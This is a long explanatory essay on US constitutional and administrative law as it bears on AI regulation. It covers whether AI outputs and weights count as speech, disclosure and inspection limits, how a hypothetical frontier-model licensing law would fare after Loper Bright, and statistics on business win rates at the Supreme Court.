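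Colorado barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with clients, challenged the ban. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight Supreme Court justices held that the law discriminated by viewpoint as applied to her, because it allowed her to support a client's transition but not to help a client who wanted the opposite. The lower courts had treated talk therapy as professional conduct and applied the most lenient test. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it a treatment. The Court returned the case to the lower courts for more rigorous review and did not disturb the ban on physical techniques.

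NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies that often sues states, sees *Chiles* as the end of a "labeling game" in which states describe rules about online speech as rules about conduct. The decision would make it hard to defend a law forbidding a chatbot to express a particular opinion about mental health, if the chatbot's output counts as speech. It threatens other AI laws much less. Gorsuch kept the exceptions for factual disclosures in commercial speech and for laws that regulate conduct and only incidentally affect speech. He also distinguished Colorado's ban from malpractice suits, which leave more room for speech because the plaintiff has to prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. By the same reasoning, a law that makes a developer pay for proven harm is easier to defend than one that lists forbidden answers.

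### Whether code, weights and outputs are speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s and wanted to publish it, but federal export rules required a license. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit held that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas. It also held that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. The full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The opinion is still influential, but it isn't binding because it was withdrawn.

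Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that the government can regulate what code does if the regulation passes intermediate scrutiny.

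*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) involved a program that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures. The seller told customers to follow the signals without using their own judgment. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that such signals were not protected speech because they worked like commands to a machine, and it allowed the government to require the seller to register as a trading adviser. The case would help a state regulate an AI agent that trades shares or operates equipment on its own, but not a chatbot that explains how currency markets work.

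A frontier model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Their paper supports regulating dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The best reason for their conclusion is that nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. But a digital music file is also a long list of numbers that nobody reads, and a ban on selling it would still restrict speech because of what listeners hear when a machine plays it. If weights resemble a music file, their protection depends on whether a model's outputs are speech.

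Judge Conway considered that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case against the developers of Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking with one of the app's characters, died by suicide in 2024. In her May 2025 order, Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, comparing it to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to assert its customers' rights. But she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what the two had in common.

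Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*. Barrett had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and the model decides which posts those are. Conway thought Character.AI's output resembled that scenario. She also let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as its design, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A developer could therefore face liability for failing to check users' ages even if a later court decided that all the output was protected speech.

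Character.AI wanted an immediate appeal. FIRE, a free speech organization, argued in a supporting brief that the order broke with the tradition of protecting new technologies as fully as the printing press. The judge declined to allow an early appeal, according to the digital rights group EFF. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in principle to settle this suit and others brought by families (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Conway's order is one trial judge's provisional view, which other courts do not have to follow. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts it with a Georgia state court ruling suggesting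 that chatbot output could be expressive. In 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review concluded that courts had not yet given definitive guidance.

Most of the commentary favors First Amendment protection for AI outputs. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that many outputs are protected, and Mei reaches the same conclusion but regrets its effect on regulation. Barthold (2026) makes the fullest argument in *AI + 1A*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, relying on a company's right to make editorial choices and the public's right to receive information.

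Under the editorial argument, a developer expresses itself by selecting training data and deciding what a model should refuse to do, as a newspaper editor does by choosing articles. This is convincing for a rule the developer deliberately taught the model, such as a refusal to insult people, but much less so for an answer that nobody at the company chose or foresaw, which is the difficulty Barrett raised. Barthold argues that requiring a human choice behind each output is legally wrong and unworkable.

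The argument that the First Amendment protects listeners does not depend on a human author. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court relied on the rights of mail recipients to strike down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold adds *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court refused to hold a bookseller responsible for every book in his shop, because booksellers who feared liability would stock fewer books and customers would lose access to lawful ones. A state that punished developers for any bad answer could similarly reduce users' access to lawful output. *Bellotti*, the 1978 decision on corporate spending in referendums, also protected speech for the sake of its audience, so the Supreme Court would not need a new theory to protect chatbot output.

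The Supreme Court will probably hold that the First Amendment protects ordinary conversation with a chatbot, at least on the basis of users' rights. That would not make AI developers immune from regulation. Books are speech, but publishers still pay taxes, obey labor law and can be sued for defamation. EFF, which favors protection, accepts that states may regulate chatbots if they tailor the rules to the harm. Barthold thinks the Constitution allows much less regulation, and argues that bans on AI companions for minors and sweeping bans on expert advice from AI would fail strict scrutiny.

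### Two lawsuits over platform reports

X, formerly Twitter, sued over a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. Each company had to state whether its terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after a later amendment, the distribution of controlled substances. It also had to describe its policies on these subjects and report how many posts it had flagged and acted on, broken down by category and by format (text, images or video).

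The trial judge found the reports factual and uncontroversial enough for *Zauderer*, while admitting that they did not look much like commercial speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision as to the reports on these categories. It held that they were not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements, did not propose a sale and served no economic purpose of the company. They also revealed opinions, since a company has to decide whether a post about election fraud is "misinformation" before it can report how much misinformation it removes. California called the law a transparency measure about a product, but the judges replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" They applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

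The ruling is limited in scope. X did not appeal the duty to post its terms of service for users. The court left open whether California could require companies to give the attorney general their terms of service and describe how they enforce them, without mentioning particular kinds of content. It also treated some warnings on retail products as commercial speech.

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act requires platforms to disclose how they police nearly the same subjects as California's law, from hate speech to foreign interference in politics. X sued again, but federal judge John Cronan in Manhattan dismissed the suit on August 26, 2026, as Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters. Cronan rejected the argument that New York had violated the First Amendment by threatening X with lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed sensitive and controversial speech.

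The two outcomes are hard to reconcile, but neither court had to follow the other. The Second Circuit, whose precedents bind Cronan, had long applied *Zauderer* to disclosures that inform the public rather than prevent deception, including mercury labels on light bulbs and calorie counts on menus. The Ninth Circuit's decision carries more weight because it comes from an appeals court and binds trial judges across the West. But it concerned a preliminary injunction, while Cronan's ruling ended the case in his court.

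If the appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court may step in. A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, argues that *Zauderer* never fit platform reports, because the test arose from a case about advertisements that could mislead clients about costs. It predicts that Justice Clarence Thomas, who has criticized the test, will welcome the Ninth Circuit's approach. But Thomas is only one justice, and Kagan's opinion in *Moody* treated *Zauderer* as the starting point for at least some disclosures by platforms.

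### Trade secrets and inspections

A developer that has to reveal how its model works can also object that the government is taking its property. Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell pesticides, and the agency could disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes.

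Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on when it had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, so using or disclosing data submitted then in breach of that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted after 1978, because it had accepted the law's open allowance for such use and disclosure in exchange for permission to sell. Even for the earlier data, the normal remedy was money, not an order to stop the disclosure.

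An AI law that states in advance what developers must reveal is therefore much safer from a takings challenge than one that breaks an earlier promise of secrecy, but a court could still block it. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each cigarette brand and allowed the state to publish the lists. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked the law as a taking. Publishing the lists would have destroyed the value of the recipes, and the judges did not accept that the right to sell a lawful product was a benefit the state could offer in exchange for them. xAI has made a similar claim against California's law on training data.

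The Fourth Amendment limits inspections. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to police on demand, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), five justices struck down the inspection requirement because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. An administrative subpoena, which an official can issue and the business can challenge before facing any penalty, would have been enough without a full criminal search warrant.

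The rule on inspections is looser for closely regulated industries, whose owners cannot expect much privacy from inspectors. The Court counted only four such industries: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, even though states had long licensed and taxed them. Frontier AI has a much shorter history of regulation than hotels, so a state could not safely assume that it qualifies as closely regulated.

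### Three rules for one developer

Suppose a state requires companies that build frontier models to (a) publish a safety framework, (b) let government testers examine their unreleased models, and (c) obtain a license before releasing a model.

The company would likely claim that rule (a) compels speech, and it would ask for strict scrutiny. It would argue that a safety framework is not an advertisement and that experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so the state is forcing it to take a position in a public debate. Besides *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it could cite a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision on California's design code for children's websites. According to the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group that opposed the law, the court found that a duty to write reports assessing risks to children fell far short of satisfying strict scrutiny. The law required companies to judge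 in those reports whether children might see harmful content.

The state would defend rule (a) under *Zauderer*, arguing that the framework describes the company's own product and tests, and that the company decides what the framework contains. A developer that does not believe in catastrophic risk could publish a framework saying that it does not test for it. The state has the better argument if the rule requires the company to describe what it does. The rule becomes vulnerable if it requires the company to rate its model's political bias or measure how much "misinformation" the model produces. Courts would probably uphold a carefully drafted version, similar to those California and New York already have, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether a safety framework is commercial speech.

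Rule (b) mainly raises a Fourth Amendment claim. The state does not need special authority to test a model that is already on sale, because its staff can use the model like any other customer. But access to an unreleased model may let testers see weights worth billions of dollars, and a leak could not be undone. Under *Patel*, the company would argue that it must be able to object before it faces a penalty. The state could reply that ordinary inspections cannot show what a model can do, and that a developer that controlled every test could hide a dangerous result.

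Neither of the state's points justifies denying a developer the chance to go to a judge before complying with an inspection order. A law would probably survive if it allowed that challenge, limited what testers may copy and punished leaks. A law that allowed surprise inspections and immediate fines for refusing them would probably be struck down, unless a court treated frontier AI as a closely regulated industry, a question the Supreme Court has never considered. The developer could also claim that the state had taken its trade secrets, but under *Monsanto* that claim is weak if the state keeps the secrets confidential and uses them only to assess safety. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) strengthened owners' rights to keep people off their land, but the Court wrote that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings.

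The company would attack rule (c) as a prior restraint. It would compare the state to a censor who reads every book before publication, and it could cite *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), in which the Court struck down a Texas law requiring union organizers to obtain a permit before recruiting workers. Its case is strongest if it wants to publish the weights for anyone to download, because that resembles Bernstein's posting of his program more than the sale of a service. The state would argue that the rule concerns what a model can do, as drug licensing concerns what a drug does to the body. *Vartuli* and *Junger* support that argument.

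The outcome would probably depend on the criteria for granting the license. If officials could refuse a license because a model gives inaccurate or biased answers about politics, a court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny and strike down the rule. Gorsuch observed in *Chiles* that licensing laws have traditionally addressed professionals' qualifications, not the opinions they may express. If officials could refuse a license only when tests show that the model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, the state could argue for intermediate scrutiny. The company would respond that instructions for building a weapon are also content, and *Chiles* gives that argument some support.

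The state might win even under a demanding test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court applied close scrutiny to a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups and upheld it, deferring to the government's judgment about national security. But that was a federal law, and courts may defer less to a state on national security.

Courts also examine the licensing procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Court required licensing officials to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof in court and allow prompt review by a judge. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a requirement for approval before release as an administrative prior restraint of this kind and to uphold it if the safeguards are adequate. That prediction is reasonable for a narrow law about severe dangers, but it is the least certain of the three. The Supreme Court has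 not decided whether weights are speech or how much danger would justify holding back a model.

A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher call it a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1979 a federal judge blocked The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

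Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a bigger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment. Rulemaking may be too slow for a technology that changes within months, and a federal agency could not require licenses unless Congress had clearly authorized them.

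## How courts have limited what federal agencies may decide

A company can defeat a federal rule by showing that Congress never gave the agency the power to issue it, without claiming any right of its own. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has made that easier. It has also changed how agencies impose fines, how long their rules stay open to challenge and who controls the officials in charge. The limits on agency power matter for AI because most of the statutes an agency could use are older than frontier models, and none mentions them.

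### Who decides what a statute means

The Clean Air Act requires permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency decided that a whole factory could count as one source, so a company could add a polluting machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the factory. An environmental group sued and lost in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Supreme Court told judges to ask first whether Congress had settled the precise issue. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they thought another reading was better (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

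Forty years later, fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on some trips. Six justices overruled *Chevron* in the resulting case, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how agencies act and how courts review them. The act directs courts to decide all relevant questions of law. Roberts wrote that every statute has a "single, best meaning" and that judges must find it themselves.

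Agencies keep some influence. A judge may still give weight to an agency's view if it is persuasive, for instance because it is long-standing or draws on technical expertise. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* reports that appeals courts disagree about how much weight to give. Congress can also give an agency discretion by letting it define a term or by using flexible words such as "appropriate." The court then checks only that the agency stayed within the statute's limits and acted reasonably.

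A new administration could once change the meaning of an ambiguous statute. The health department read "sex" in the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination one way in 2016, then changed its reading in 2020 and again in 2024. According to *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, an essay in a Yale law journal's bulletin, opponents and supporters of a policy now race to court to lock in the reading they prefer.

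### Questions too important for vague words

The Clean Air Act also lets the EPA set limits for power plants according to the "best system of emission reduction." The agency read this as permission to shift electricity generation from coal toward cleaner sources. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court disagreed, even though the words could be read that way. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. A few months earlier, the Court had blocked a vaccine-or-test rule covering 84 million workers, and in 2023 it rejected a plan to cancel $430 billion in student debt. Agencies could once expect deference when they stretched broad language to cover a new problem, but they now risk losing if the problem exceeds a threshold of importance that the Court has never precisely defined.

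President Trump based many of his 2025 tariffs on a 1977 emergency statute that lets a president "regulate" imports. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that the statute does not authorize tariffs. The government had collected more than $200 billion by then. Six justices agreed on the result, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts pointed out that no earlier president had used the statute for tariffs in its half century. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

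Six justices still seem willing to apply the major questions doctrine to a domestic rule, such as a safety test for AI models sold in the United States. The doctrine looks more tenuous after the tariff decision, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), and that is right for presidential powers over foreign affairs. But the three dissenters, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, wanted to keep the doctrine and make an exception for foreign affairs.

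Courts can strike down even a clear statute if Congress gives away too much of its own power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a conservative group made this argument against a program that collects money from telephone companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Six justices upheld the program because the statute specified whom the Federal Communications Commission should help and limited how much it could collect. An agency can exercise broad powers if Congress states a purpose and sets limits.

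### Fines, deadlines and dismissals

The Securities and Exchange Commission could once seek fines for fraud before its in-house judges. It ordered George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm to pay $300,000 for misleading investors. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitles a defendant in such a case to a jury, so the agency must now go to federal court. The ruling does not cover every fine. *Atlas Roofing* (1977) had allowed in-house penalties for breaking workplace safety rules, and the Court distinguished that case because those rules created new duties, whereas the ban on securities fraud resembles a traditional claim for fraud.

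A company normally has six years to sue over a federal rule. Most appeals courts used to count from the rule's publication, so an agency could eventually treat the rule as safe from direct challenge. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six years begin when the rule first injures the plaintiff. It therefore allowed a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 to challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. Under this holding, a company founded this year can challenge a rule from the 1990s that injures it.

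Congress tried to keep some agencies independent of the president. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms, and a president could fire them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled for him in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. The Court preserved the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors the same day. Members of dozens of other commissions probably now serve at the president's pleasure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

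*Slaughter* leaves the FTC's regulatory powers intact, so the agency can still write rules, investigate companies and sue them. But the president can now fire a commissioner for pursuing an AI company against the president's wishes. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, observed that Congress might never have given commissions such broad powers if they had not been independent. Congress may need a majority large enough to override a veto to take those powers back.

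### What lower courts have done since *Loper Bright*

Before *Loper Bright*, agencies won most disputes about what a statute meant. Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* examined 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 through 2013. The courts upheld 71 percent, and agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when judges applied *Chevron* than when they did not. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, by the Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, covers 91 decisions in the 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Agencies won 52 of them, or 57 percent.

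The two figures give only a rough measure of the ruling's effect, because the studies selected different cases from different courts. The breakdown of the 91 decisions is more useful to someone drafting a law. Agencies won 16 of 18 cases when judges concluded that Congress had given the agency discretion, but only 4 of 19 when judges thought the statute unambiguous. Part of that gap is circular, because finding a statute unambiguous often means finding that it clearly contradicts the agency's reading.

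New rules have fared worse in court than individual agency decisions. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, counted rulings that cited the case in the six months after it was decided. Courts blocked, struck down or sent back new rules in 31 of 37 rulings (84 percent), but upheld agency orders, including permits and enforcement actions, in 54 of 76 (71 percent). Several of the 37 rulings concerned the same rule, and Craig thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable even without *Loper Bright*. Still, a safety test for every frontier developer would be a new rule, the kind of agency action that usually lost in these rulings.

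Legal rules on deference may matter less than lawyers assume. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models to analyze about 500,000 published federal cases going back to 1875 and found no consistent link between the prevailing law of deference and how often agencies won. Stiglitz suggests that busy judges tend to defer whatever the formal rule is. But agencies may try bolder readings of statutes when courts are lenient, which would keep the win rate steady even if deference had a large effect. His data end before *Loper Bright*.

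In January 2026, a Justice Department attorney said that appeals courts had mostly continued to uphold agencies (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). But agencies' win rates cover only rules that someone challenged, and the Institute for Policy Integrity (2024) found that most of the 1,870 major rules issued from 1996 through 2023 never faced a lawsuit. Win rates also leave out rules that an agency never wrote because its lawyers expected to lose.

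### A safety test without a new statute

Suppose the FTC orders frontier developers to pass a government safety test before releasing a model. The FTC relies on its existing power to prohibit "unfair" business practices. By statute, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC argues that releasing an untested frontier model meets this definition.

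The developers sue before the rule takes effect. The judge starts with the statute, because courts avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case without them. Under *Chevron*, the FTC would have needed only a reasonable reading of the statute, but since *Loper Bright* the judge decides independently whether a power to prohibit unfair practices includes a power to approve products in advance. The FTC's best reply is that Congress chose the flexible word "unfair" to give the agency discretion.

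A similar dispute suggests that the FTC would struggle. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical "devices," issued a rule defining the term to include diagnostic tests that a single laboratory develops and uses. The statute defines devices broadly, but in 2025 a federal judge struck down the rule nationwide, and the Trump administration did not appeal. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* concludes that a court might well have upheld the rule under *Chevron*.

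If the FTC's rule survived that step, the major questions doctrine would probably defeat it before the judge reached any First Amendment claim, because control over the release of the most capable AI models has great economic and political importance. The developers would argue that the FTC had never used its power over "unfair" practices to license software, and that Congress is still considering AI bills. In *West Virginia*, the Court ruled against the EPA partly because Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program.

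Congress could pass a law forbidding the release of any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power until the FTC certifies that the model has passed tests for severe dangers, such as helping to build biological weapons. The law could authorize the FTC to choose the tests it considers necessary. Mark and Scher use aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing as models for such a system, and all three rest on statutes.

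The major questions objection no longer applies, because Congress has decided the major question itself. Under *Loper Bright*, judges still decide what the law means, but the best reading is now that the FTC chooses the tests. The agency could still lose in court if it added a test for political bias, which has nothing to do with severe dangers. An objection to the delegation would probably fail too, since the law identifies which models and dangers it covers.

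The other limits remain, though careful drafting can reduce them. If the FTC could fine developers in-house, developers would invoke *Jarkesy*, and the FTC would answer that a missed safety test is closer to *Atlas Roofing* than to fraud. Congress could avoid this dispute by requiring the FTC to seek fines in court. It could also override *Corner Post* by setting a short deadline for lawsuits that runs from the rule's publication. It probably could not stop a president from firing commissioners who refused to certify a favored company's model. Developers could also still bring First Amendment claims, including that the law is a prior restraint.

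### Whether limits on agencies give power to companies

Supporters say these doctrines return decisions to elected legislators. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favors limited government, argues that Congress is the most politically accountable branch and should legislate itself instead of leaving that to unelected officials. On this view, the FTC should lose the first case because nobody in Congress has ever voted for a licensing system for AI.

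The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* calls the decision "anti-democratic" and predicts that it will reinforce existing disparities of power. Congress often chooses broad words because it cannot foresee every problem, so a court that later demands specific words may be overriding Congress's choice. A new statute needs approval from the House and the president, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. An opponent who blocks it at any of these stages preserves the status quo, which for AI may mean no federal rule.

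The disagreement depends largely on what happens after an agency loses in court. The first reading is right if Congress then passes a clearer law; if Congress does nothing, whoever wanted no rule has won. A developer that opposes safety testing gains from inaction, but one that wants a federal agency to displace state AI laws loses, because the agency would also need authority from Congress to do that. These limits do not apply to state legislatures.

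The doctrines limiting agencies' power favor federal inaction more than they favor companies. *Chevron* helped industry by upholding a looser pollution rule, and a court that owes agencies no deference can also strike down a rule that loosens regulation. Small businesses and 12 states challenged the president in the tariff litigation and won. But federal inaction on mandatory testing of frontier models leaves the decision to developers unless a state steps in.

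The government has more room when it relies on national security. Roberts accepted in *Learning Resources* that Congress may intend to give presidents substantial flexibility in that field, though he rejected a general exception for emergencies. The 1977 statute does not mention tariffs, but it lets a president block or prohibit exports in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. An emergency order keeping a model from foreign customers would therefore have firmer support in the text than the tariffs had. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law *Loper Bright* rests on. The Commerce Department relied on export controls, not consumer protection law, for its 2026 order on AI models.

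## What statistics on court decisions show about business and the Supreme Court

Businesses won 41 percent of their Supreme Court cases over the century that ended in 2021, and 63 percent under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005. Epstein and Gulati (2022), in *A Century of Business in the Supreme Court, 1920–2020*, began with 11,121 argued cases and kept the 4,070 in which a business was the named party on only one side, facing an opponent such as a worker, union, customer or government. They counted a win for business whenever the business won its case.

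| Chief Justice (terms) | Business win rate | Share of these cases in which the federal government was the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Taft (1921–29) | 47% | 39% |
| Hughes (1929–40) | 35% | 36% |
| Stone (1941–45) | 31% | 54% |
| Vinson (1946–52) | 37% | 58% |
| Warren (1953–68) | 29% | 49% |
| Burger (1969–85) | 43% | 33% |
| Rehnquist (1986–2004) | 48% | 23% |
| Roberts (2005–20) | 63% | 21% |

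The rate also rose during Roberts's tenure, from an average of 53 percent in his first six terms to 71 percent in the next ten. The figures for single terms are less reliable, because the Roberts Court decided only about 17 of these cases a term and one case could move the rate by about six points. The title of Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Why Corporations Always Win at the Supreme Court* is wrong even for the Roberts years, when businesses lost more than a third of their cases.

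### What a win rate leaves out

The method comes from Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), who applied it in *How Business Fares in the Supreme Court* to 1,759 cases from the 1946 through 2011 terms. They acknowledged its weaknesses with an example in which makers of patented drugs persuade the Food and Drug Administration to demand more testing from a maker of generic drugs, which sues and loses. The method counts this as a loss for business, even though the larger companies that wanted the testing got it. It would also count a loss for business if a large AI developer persuaded an agency to impose expensive tests and a small rival challenged them in court and lost.

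A win rate also gives every case the same weight. *Loper Bright*, which changed how courts review every federal agency, would count as one business win, the same as a win in a dispute over one worker's injury. *West Virginia v. EPA* would not count, because the first-named party was a state. Such omissions are common. From 1979 through 2006, no business was a named party in 38 of the 178 Supreme Court cases in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed briefs. The method also leaves out the 255 cases that Epstein and colleagues found with businesses on both sides.

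Even simple counts of business wins can differ. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Grants Cert and Rules for Businesses*, an early version of the 2013 study put business's win rate at 61 percent in Roberts's first five terms. Epstein and Gulati's figures for the same terms average 50 percent.

### How the choice of cases can raise the win rate

The cases that reach a decision are a poor sample of all disputes between businesses and their opponents, because both the justices and the companies help select them. The justices choose which cases to hear and turn away thousands of petitions a year. A company that expects to lose can settle, as Character.AI did before any appeals court had ruled on whether its chatbot's output was speech. A company that faces many similar lawsuits can settle those it is likely to lose and take a stronger case to the Supreme Court.

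The effect can be large. The side that lost in the lower court and asks the Supreme Court to reverse is called the petitioner, and the other side is the respondent. Petitioners win more often, because the justices mostly take cases in order to correct what they see as mistakes. In an invented example, a court always rules for the petitioner 60 percent of the time, whether or not the petitioner is a business:

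- In the first decade it hears 100 business cases, and businesses are the petitioners in 30. They win 18 of those, and 28 of the 70 in which they are respondents, for a win rate of 46 percent.
- Lower courts then start ruling against companies more often, so more companies petition. In the second decade businesses are the petitioners in 70 of 100 cases. They win 42 of those and 12 of the other 30, for a win rate of 54 percent.

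The win rate has risen by eight points although the judges treat businesses exactly as before.

Something similar happened at the real Court. Epstein and colleagues found that businesses were the petitioners in 35 percent of their cases from 1946 to 1968 and in 65 percent from 2005 on. Businesses' win rate also rose in both roles, from 45 to 64 percent as petitioners and from 23 to 37 percent as respondents. These figures imply that their overall win rate rose from about 31 to 55 percent. If businesses had still been the petitioners in only 35 percent of cases, the later rate would have been about 46 percent, so the change in who petitioned accounts for roughly a third of the rise.

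That third may also reflect the justices' leanings, since a Court that favors business will grant more petitions from businesses. The remaining two-thirds may not all come from those leanings, because the cases within each group may have changed as well. James Copland, a critic whom Epstein and Gulati cite, thinks a different mix of cases is by far the more likely explanation.

The best evidence against Copland comes from five justices who served under both Rehnquist and Roberts. After Roberts and Samuel Alito joined the Court, the estimated chance of a vote for business rose from 52 to 56 percent for Scalia, Kennedy and Thomas, but fell from 38 to 32 percent for Ginsburg and Breyer. If businesses had only been bringing stronger cases, all five should have moved in the same direction. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the Court began taking cases in which business had a weaker argument,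 so business lost liberal votes, and that the three conservatives voted with their new colleagues to preserve a majority. The shifts are small, but the mix of cases alone can't easily explain them.

Public opinion does not explain the trend either. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in major companies fell from 31 percent in 1973 to 17 percent in 2021, while businesses were winning more often.

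### Votes for business and votes for the rich

In *Ruling for the Rich*, the economists Prat, Scott Morton and Spitz (2026) classified a vote as "pro-rich" if it favored an outcome that directly moved resources toward the side more likely to be wealthy. They describe the procedure in *The Supreme Court's Pro-Wealthy Bias Is Growing* (2026). They excluded unanimous decisions, which left 5,012 cases from 1953 to 2022, and student assistants found 1,782 with a direct economic effect.

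In 1953, justices appointed by either party cast pro-rich votes in 40 to 45 percent of these cases. By 2022, the average was about 70 percent for Republican appointees and 35 percent for Democratic ones. The economists also used a statistical model to try to correct for changes in the cases. Because justices with overlapping terms vote on the same cases, the model can estimate separately how far each case favored one side and how far each justice leaned. For a neutral case in 2022, the estimated chance of a pro-rich vote is 74 percent for a typical Republican appointee and 27 percent for a typical Democratic appointee.

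The classification has drawn most of the criticism. The economists explain in a column, reprinted by Naked Capitalism as *Ruling for the Rich* (2026), that they count a company's victory over a regulator as pro-rich because the wealthiest tenth of households own about 80 percent of the stock market. They do not distinguish between kinds of company. The 2026 tariff decision would therefore probably count as pro-rich, even though it was a victory for small businesses over the president and all three Democratic appointees voted for it.

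In The New York Times article *Supreme Court Increasingly Favors the Rich, Economists Say* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Adler said it is indefensible to assume all regulation helps the poor. In *Does the Supreme Court Favor the Rich?* (2026), he adds that the study shows at most that Republican nominees have become more conservative. Gulati told the newspaper that he was uneasy at first about undergraduates making judgments that experienced lawyers find hard, but that it might be time to embrace new methods.

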